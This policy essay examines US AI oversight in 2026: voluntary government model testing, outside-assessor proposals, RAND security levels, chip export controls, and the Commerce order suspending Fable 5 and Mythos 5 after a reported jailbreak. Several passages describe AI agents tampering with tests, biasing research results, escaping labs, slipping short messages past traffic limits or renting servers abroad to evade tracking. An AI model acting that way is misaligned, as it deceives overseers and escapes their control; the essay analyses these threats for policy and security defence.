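Britain's AI Security Institute had already documented ten cases of unsanctioned action by August 2026. These are enough to establish that such behaviour happens, but not how often. A regulator would need a rate to compare models or set a limit, and calculating one would also require the number of runs.

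### Whether a company can refuse

Under the June order, developers can withhold their models until release without penalty, but lawyers doubt that a large laboratory would feel free to decline. Mondaq warns that participation may be closer to a requirement in practice, because a company that declines risks scrutiny from security officials and damage to its reputation. TechTarget adds that businesses with government contracts may need to take part as an unofficial condition of the work.

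Some of these pressures are more coercive than others. A company that skipped a government test would look reckless if a criminal later used its model to shut down a hospital, so it has a good reason to take the test even though nobody has threatened it. A government that prefers to buy from companies whose models it has tested is behaving like other large customers, though few are as large. The pressure becomes coercive if officials hint that they will use an unrelated legal power against a company that refuses testing. The directive to Anthropic, whatever the reasons for it, made such a hint easier to believe.

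Some companies want more of this testing. In June, OpenAI called for the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the office's testing, according to the report in Hindustan Times. But OpenAI was supporting a civilian office it already knew. Analysts told the newspaper that developers might change their release plans under the new process if they feared that security officials would consider a model risky and delay its release.

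Testing is voluntary under the order, but a large laboratory that sells to the government and needs its goodwill on export rules is probably less free to refuse than that word suggests. A newcomer with no federal customers would risk much less by refusing, which is a weakness if the aim is to catch every dangerous model. No company is publicly known to have declined a test, but officials do not disclose the list of participants, so outsiders might not notice if one did.

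### Proposals for an outside check

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu that the Federation of American Scientists published on 9 October, criticises the secrecy and the NSA's role. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. She wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres do technical work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and specialist staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA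 and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or power company could find out whether it qualifies.

The criteria would take little work to write and seem unlikely to give away any secrets. The proposal for outside assessors has a weakness that Liu's argument about funding doesn't address. The centres are independent of the AI companies but much less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and a laboratory that depends on defence contracts may hesitate to tell the agency that its benchmark is wrong. A second opinion from inside the same system would still be better than none, though neither proposal would change what the benchmark measures.

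AI companies have been promoting private outside firms that check their safety practices, but the companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that such firms also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

On 10 November 2026 Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about training and safety tests, before release and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. In most cases a company could release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.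 If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

This is close to the licence that section 3(c) disclaims, and Sacks would presumably oppose it. But it would give companies some protection they don't have now, because they would know when the review ends and what happens if officials do nothing. Londoño's complaint about a disguised licence would be somewhat weaker against an open one that Congress had approved. The bill would do much less for people who worry about misalignment. Its reviews would cover abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could comply fully even if no one in government checked how often its model breaks rules without being told to.

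## Whom laboratory security and chip export controls guard against

Laboratory security and chip controls take effect earlier than government testing, which usually happens only after a company has trained a model. Laboratory security limits who can copy or tamper with a model while the company is building it, and chip controls limit who can get the hardware to build one. Safety advocates asked for both measures and security officials have adopted them, so they are a good test of whether a defence against spies also works against a model that misbehaves with no spy involved.

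### RAND's five security levels

Much of the discussion of laboratory security uses a scale from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) examined what an AI company would have to do to prevent theft of its weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting known software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. They estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Each class corresponds to a security level on the scale, and a defence generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks.

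Each security level (SL) corresponds to the attackers it should stop:

- SL1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professional hackers making a moderate effort or looking for an easy target.
- SL3: criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 such operations a year.
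- SL5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL5 a company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except when it is serving customers. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the government's security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top state operation.

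RAND looked only at the theft, copying or imitation of model weights, and the attackers it ranks are people and institutions. It did not specify which security level a given model needs, and it described its scale as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

Other groups have since tried to turn the scale into plans. The Action Plan of July 2025, in AGORA's copy, called for new technical standards for data centres that could resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", but only for centres serving the military and intelligence agencies. In March 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading laboratories. They plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want laboratories to be able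 to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on what takes longest to prepare, such as shielded buildings and chips with built-in protection.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are harder to contain than weights because an engineer can explain some of them in a short conversation. Through the think tank IFP, researchers from the 2024 study have proposed a national sprint towards SL5 to protect what they describe as American strategic assets. These are all proposals or voluntary guidance, and no federal law requires commercial laboratories to reach any of the five levels.

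### Six controls and three threats

Besides theft by people, Thiergart and colleagues consider a misaligned model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the laboratory, which they call "a distinct form of insider threat". They believe defences against such a model overlap substantially with defences against foreign states, and their first draft adds none specific to misaligned AI.

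The table rates that overlap for six common controls. The ratings are judgements based on each control's purpose, not scores from RAND or the task force.

| Control | Foreign spy | Disloyal employee | Model acting without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Yes: makes it harder to plant an agent | Partly: people can change after joining | No: the checks cover people |
| Access limits | Yes: a stolen password opens fewer doors | Yes: few people can reach the weights, and none of them alone | Partly: only if they also cover the model's own accounts |
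| Encryption | Yes: an intercepted copy is unreadable | Partly: some employees need the keys | Little: the model is already running |
| Outbound-traffic limits | Yes: copying the weights out takes too long | Yes, for the same reason | Partly: they slow the copying of weights but not short messages |
| Logging | Partly: reveals an intrusion if somebody looks | Partly: may also deter | Partly: only if the logs record the model's actions and the model can't alter them |
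| Isolated networks | Yes: removes the easiest route in | Partly: the employee is already inside | Partly: blocks the route out until the company connects the model to customers |

Security and safety measures overlap most when a rogue model tries to copy its own weights out of the company. RAND estimates that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. If a company limited its outgoing line to 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte would take about 116 days to transfer, long enough for someone to notice. The limit would slow the transfer equally whether a spy, an employee or the model started it.

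But a five-kilobyte message, long enough to instruct another computer or deceive someone by email, would leave in a twentieth of a second. A limit that protects the weights may therefore do nothing to prevent harmful actions.

Access limits have a similar weakness. A company can require two senior people to approve any operation on the weights and still give a coding agent wide permission to edit files, because its work requires it. Access limits protect against the agent only if someone has considered it a possible threat. Logs have the same problem, and OpenAI took six days to notice its escaped agents.

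### What a secure laboratory can still release

A laboratory could meet every requirement of SL5, with loyal staff, an isolated network and no thefts, and still sell a coding agent that cheats. If it rewards the agent whenever a program passes its tests, the agent may learn that tampering with the tests is easier than fixing the program. Two vetted employees could then approve the agent for sale to thousands of customers. Every security control would have worked, because the controls are meant to ensure that only authorised people can release the model, not to check what it has learned.

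The problem is more serious in the draft standard's main use case, a laboratory close to automating AI research entirely, where models write and run experiments. The experiments run in confined environments with limited privileges, separate from the machines that hold the weights, and the code need not pass a full human review. Confinement can prevent an experiment from damaging the rest of the network. But if the model doing the research subtly biased its results, people might use those results to train its successor, which would then be inside the same security perimeter.

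Security still helps with safety. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can correct its own model but not a stolen copy. The draft standard also requires laboratories to screen outside data for material planted to corrupt a model, which guards against misbehaviour that an enemy causes deliberately. Thiergart and colleagues admit that reliable screening is an unsolved research problem.

The strictest measures could make some safety work harder. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights. Under the draft standard, they would have to work inside the most restricted part of the network, where interactive programming is forbidden and all code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. A researcher who now tries twenty small ideas in an afternoon might have to wait for approval of each one. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access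 to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which would leave little room for outside safety researchers. Building specialised interfaces that let people study the weights without copying them would ease the conflict.

The Action Plan acknowledges that guarding a model is different from understanding it. It says that experts often can't explain why a model produced a given output and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. It proposes a research programme on interpretability and control, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The research could help with misalignment whatever the motive for funding it, but the plan doesn't require developers to apply the results before they release a model.

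### Chip rules from 2022 to 2026

Export controls affect developers whose laboratories the United States can't inspect. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. BIS cited China's weapons programmes, military planning and surveillance as its reasons. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, responded with slower versions within the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit them.

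In January 2025, in Biden's last days in office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and China remained shut out. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those whose weights are not public. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

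Trump's policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, and in July it allowed them again. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Steptoe suggested that the administration might have reversed course to keep the world's AI industry on American chips. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the administration approved H200 sales case by case and that Nvidia had since stopped making them. Blackwell chips, a generation newer, have stayed off limits. Taking a share of the revenue does not limit what a buyer can do with the chip, though it may be sensible trade policy.

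Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. BIS's rule of 16 November 2026 therefore requires a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country on a US restricted list. The data centre has to find out who owns its customers. A chip already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if its owner later starts renting it to such a company. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling.

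The draft Chip Security Act would add chip tracking, letting companies show where their chips are through inspections, written attestations or electronic pings (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A week before the vote, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

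In a ping, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, and that the leaders of both chambers had already approved. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The same package included the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict their sales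 of chip-making equipment.

### The same training run in two countries

A worked example shows whom these rules bind. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, the size at which Biden's reporting duty began. Each of its chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. The run needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

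There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the company needs about 29,000 chips to finish in that time.

Exporting those chips to China requires a licence. An American company that uses the same chips for the same run in Texas doesn't need one, and since January 2025 it hasn't had to report the run to the federal government. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get permission to train. The licence requirement would apply only to the Chinese run even if the American run were carried out less carefully.

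Chinese companies that rent chips reach the limit much sooner. The November threshold is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company with 750 chips would need more than ten years for the run in the example. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, so it takes some account of how customers use the chips.

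The owner's nationality also matters in the five countries now subject to licensing. A Malaysian company needs an American licence to order advanced chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* notes that an American company operating a data centre there doesn't, although it has to meet reporting requirements. This distinction makes sense if the worry is smuggling, but much less if it is a dangerous training run, which would be as dangerous in either company's data centre.

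The controls would also do little about an escaped model. An AI agent that rented servers abroad through its developer's own account would pass a check for Chinese ownership. A chip-tracking system would not detect the agent either, because the chips would still be where they should be.

If governments ever agreed to limit the largest training runs, records of where chips are, kept to enforce export controls, would help them check compliance. But the Chip Security Act covers chips sent abroad, while many of the largest American training runs take place at home. The Trump administration also wants to export far more chips to friendly countries. It is trying to control who has computing power, whereas a regulator worried about misalignment would also care how much there is and what people do with it.

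### Who is behind the controls

Some opponents of chip controls think they are a safety movement's project presented as foreign policy. When David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking a permission system, he mentioned chips as well as models. In 2025 Nvidia dismissed the diffusion rule as the product of "doomer" science fiction. If these opponents were right, chip controls would be evidence that safety regulation had returned under another name.

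Safety groups support the controls. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed licences and location checks for chips in 2025. CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, campaigns for the bill in *The Chip Security Act* with arguments about smuggling and competition. It argues that with location checks, American companies could export more chips because officials would have less reason to fear diversion. A group worried about misalignment might choose those arguments because they persuade Congress, so the arguments are weak evidence of its motives.

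The history of chip export controls fits poorly with the claim that they are safety regulation under another name. BIS announced the first controls in October 2022, nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before most politicians had heard of existential risk from AI. The November 2026 rule came from an administration that rejects safety regulation, and BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed its drafting. A draft of the chip-tracking bill, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), begins with the aim of making American technology the foundation of the world's AI industry.

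Chip export controls also have broad political support. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) lists the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, and the Republican senators Pete Ricketts and Jim Banks among those pressing for the chip bills. The bills gained momentum in November after media reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy. Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded. Many of these politicians would want the controls even if nobody worried about misaligned AI.

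Nvidia has a commercial interest in the debate, having earned $2.4 billion from less-advanced chips sold to China in the three months to October 2026. Banks says the company spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Congress left that measure out of the 2025 defence bill. Neither Nvidia's commercial motive nor the current bill's supporters' fear of misalignment makes their arguments wrong.

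The practical objections deserve more attention than the argument over motives. Nvidia said it wanted no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. CAIS Action Fund replied that the Chip Security Act can't be read as requiring anything that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. That reply addresses the fear of deliberate sabotage but not of accidental flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, a government-backed encryption device from the 1990s. Officials insisted it was secure until a researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw.

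The ban on kill switches is also evidence about who shaped the bill. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted chips that could switch themselves off in countries where they weren't allowed. Being able to disable chips remotely might help people stop an AI system they had lost control of. The bill would require companies only to know where their chips are, which is enough to catch a smuggler.

It is still uncertain whether tracking would work at scale, but the industry's objection has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. On 30 November Nvidia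 announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its software for locating chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* described the company's new openness to export limits as a notable shift. Basic tracking now looks feasible, although determined smugglers will be harder to track than cooperative customers.

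### Time for safety, or a reason to race

Even controls aimed entirely at China could make AI safer if they gave American developers more time. A company twelve months ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months on testing and still release first, which a company two weeks ahead can't do. But the same controls might convince the United States and China that they are in a race they must not lose.

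A simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, helps show when each effect would dominate. Two teams are trying to build a very powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

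Suppose the leader's capability is ahead by an amount *d*, and both teams know it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore hold back as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

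The leader can maintain a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *d* is its lead and *e* is enmity. If the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.2. Tripling the lead raises the safety level to 0.6, which supports the case for export controls. But if the controls double both the lead and enmity, the safety level does not change.

The model also shows why a lead over China may not be enough. If a second American company is only 0.1 behind the leader and just as hostile, the leader's safety level stays at 0.2 however far behind the Chinese company falls. Chip export controls don't widen the gap between American laboratories. The model leaves out much, including laws, customers and the possibility that there is no single winner, so its numbers are only illustrations.

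The evidence on the lead is mixed. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests that the lead leaves some time to use, but Abiri's figures show Chinese models catching up while the controls were in force. They might have caught up faster with unlimited chips. Nobody can test this, and smuggling and rented servers meant that the controls never applied fully. According to RAND's work on algorithmic insights, leaks of know-how could also erode a lead, and chip controls can't prevent those leaks.

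The effect on hostility between the two countries is harder to measure. China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", but Trump and Xi were still due to meet in Shenzhen that week. The controls have probably also given China more reason to make its own advanced chips, which would eventually shorten the American lead. The Match Act is meant to prevent this by making chip-making equipment harder to get.

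American policy so far offers little evidence that anyone plans to use the lead to improve safety. In the weeks after CAISI's estimate, the White House shortened its proposed review of new models to 30 days. The administration was also willing to sell H200 chips to China, which would shorten the lead in exchange for revenue and market share. The draft SL5 standard also takes competitive pressure into account. It is meant to let laboratories tighten security later without slowing down now.

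The companies' own decisions would provide better evidence. Researchers could compare how long each laboratory holds a finished model for testing when its nearest rival is close and when that rival is far behind. If the testing period grows with the lead over other American laboratories but not with the lead over China, then slowing China does little for safety, and a rule that applied to all the American companies would probably do more.

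## The 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The chip rules are public and name the hardware and destinations in advance. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used the same body of law in a private letter to one American company about a model already on sale. The case is a good test of how a security power works when officials use it to regulate a product.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its best hacking models defensively. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class.

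Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Reuters' report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why these two models posed that risk. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes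 to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). By midnight nobody could use either model.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). An annex named the partners, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 began to return the next day.

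### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

An "is informed" letter usually concerns a few buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used such letters to tell chip companies they need a licence to supply particular customers. The companies know who those customers are and can stop shipments to them.

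Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in the world, which in the export rules means roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. It applied to foreigners inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in San Francisco who shows a controlled design to a Canadian colleague has legally exported it to Canada.

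Anthropic didn't know which of its users were foreign. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that people open accounts with an email address and a registration form that doesn't ask about citizenship. The company can guess a user's location from an internet address, but users can easily disguise it. Location is also a poor guide to nationality, since a Canadian and an American may work in the same San Francisco office. Other companies had built the models into their own software and automated agents. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned those companies that they might be making deemed exports too if their foreign employees could reach the models through an internal tool.

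The order took effect at once, so Anthropic turned both models off for everybody. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it drew more attention than blocking only foreigners would have. For Fable 5, the company seems to have had no alternative on a Friday evening under threat of prosecution. It had a little more choice over Mythos 5, which had few users, but each partner would still have had to keep its foreign staff away from the model until the second letter exempted them.

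The restriction was also easy to evade. R Street observed that the order would still have let an American ask the model questions and send the answers abroad. A complete shutdown prevented that, but Lutnick hadn't asked for one.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, gave the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown it could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He also said that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration turned to export controls reluctantly, because the company had put a consumer product ahead of safety.

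On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic replied that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the results it had seen were minor flaws that other public models could find without being jailbroken. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports tests in which three other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating an attack, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

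Anthropic uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. For Fable 5, the company set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A user could therefore bypass the classifiers and still be far from obtaining anything dangerous. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got past the safeguards but obtained only harmless material.

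Both accounts may be partly right. If cheaper models can reproduce the results, the results themselves were not very dangerous. But officials also had to consider whether the same technique could lead to something worse. The model behind the safeguards was the one in Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of that extra ability. It had an obvious interest in saying so, although anyone with access to the Amazon report could repeat Anthropic's comparison with other models.

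The best available check on the government's case for the order is the work of its own testers at CAISI. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the export-control office, BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but that judgement is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Outsiders can't settle the question because officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its findings.

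To get the model back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. If the company's tests are right, this change did more to reassure officials than to hinder hackers, because blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities.

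The other changes may matter more. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, computing power and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. It also began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Under the draft, severity depends on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Officials had no agreed scale of this kind on 12 June. By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon finding would have scored very low on the first criterion.

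### The statute and the control category

Early accounts of the legal basis differ because the letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Just Security guessed that the order relied on a power over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers who analysed the published text agree on what Lutnick cited. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he named two authorities.

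The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. He paired it with section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. That section lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use in certain countries. The order was therefore a control on military-intelligence end use, and did not depend on the weapons provisions, sanctions law or an entry in the government's list of controlled items. The one list entry that would have covered model weights came from Biden's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule.

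Both authorities are an awkward legal basis for the order. The regulation applies to named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas the order applied to Canadians and Britons too. Mayer Brown found some public evidence for the fear about foreign intelligence services but no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide licence requirement. A Chinese agent can open an account in Toronto, which officials could cite to defend the order's wider reach. But an agent could also open one in Texas under an American's name, and the order did nothing to prevent that.

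The statute poses a procedural problem. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised it in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They pointed out that the Act requires interagency consultation and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether it had done either. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't need one. His answer deals with the regulation rather than the statute the members had asked about.

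### Whether using a model is an export

The larger legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question and gets a reply. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote about three things the government might be trying to control.

The model's weights fit most easily into export law because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who handle them, and the company might need some of those employees to repair the safeguards.

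The controlled technology could also be the model's answers. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate dangerous answers from the rest, which is the factual question the two sides disputed.

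The last possibility is access to the running model, where Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was far from clear. He still called its legal framework "facially plausible" overall.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, was written with access to the letter and is more sceptical. Lutnick's order names the models, not any category of answer, so the argument about dangerous answers doesn't fit it. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that the mere ability to access a technology is not a release if nothing reveals how the technology works. Someone using Fable 5 sees its replies but not its weights, design or code.

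The government will probably point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough questions can reproduce a model, giving access to it resembles releasing it slowly. The essay responds that a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the machine-readable version. The comparison is good but incomplete, because distillation may be much cheaper than reverse-engineering a program, and neither the essay nor the letter offers evidence on that.

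Past practice also counts against the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export, and companies have relied on those opinions ever since. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* notes that the 2014 opinion dealt with what is now called software as a service. The House seems to have shared BIS's understanding, since it voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access. Lutnick in effect claimed that power in June, though according to Timewell (2026) the bill was still in a Senate committee in August.

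No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful, so BIS can claim the same authority again. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and emergency economic powers allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers mentioned in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

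### The best case for the government

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) makes an export lawyer's case for the order. In this reading, export controls have always covered software and know-how as well as equipment, and a model with both civilian and military uses is exactly the kind of thing they are meant to control. If officials think a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous hacking skills, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details afterwards.

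The consequences of a mistake support her argument. Commerce can restore a model if it suspends one without good reason, as it did within three weeks, but if it waits and the danger is real, nobody can take back a working attack from the people who have it. Congress provided for interim controls because new technology arrives faster than rules do. Anthropic also concedes that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

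The reasoning behind the order was precautionary. Nobody claimed that Fable 5 had harmed anyone, and the restriction lasted until officials were satisfied with the safeguards. The administration had rejected precautionary rules for AI, but within three days of a product launch it imposed something very close to one on a single company.

The argument is weaker on the order's scope. Caution about Fable 5 doesn't explain why vetted American companies lost access to Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and which they were using to defend their own systems. It also doesn't explain why models that could reproduce the worrying result stayed on sale.

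### Whether this was preclearance

R Street wrote after the shutdown that the directive "is the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed", referring to the executive order of 2 June, whose section on model review authorises no mandatory licence. That description doesn't quite fit the events of 12 June, because preclearance requires a company to get permission before releasing a product, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier without needing any.

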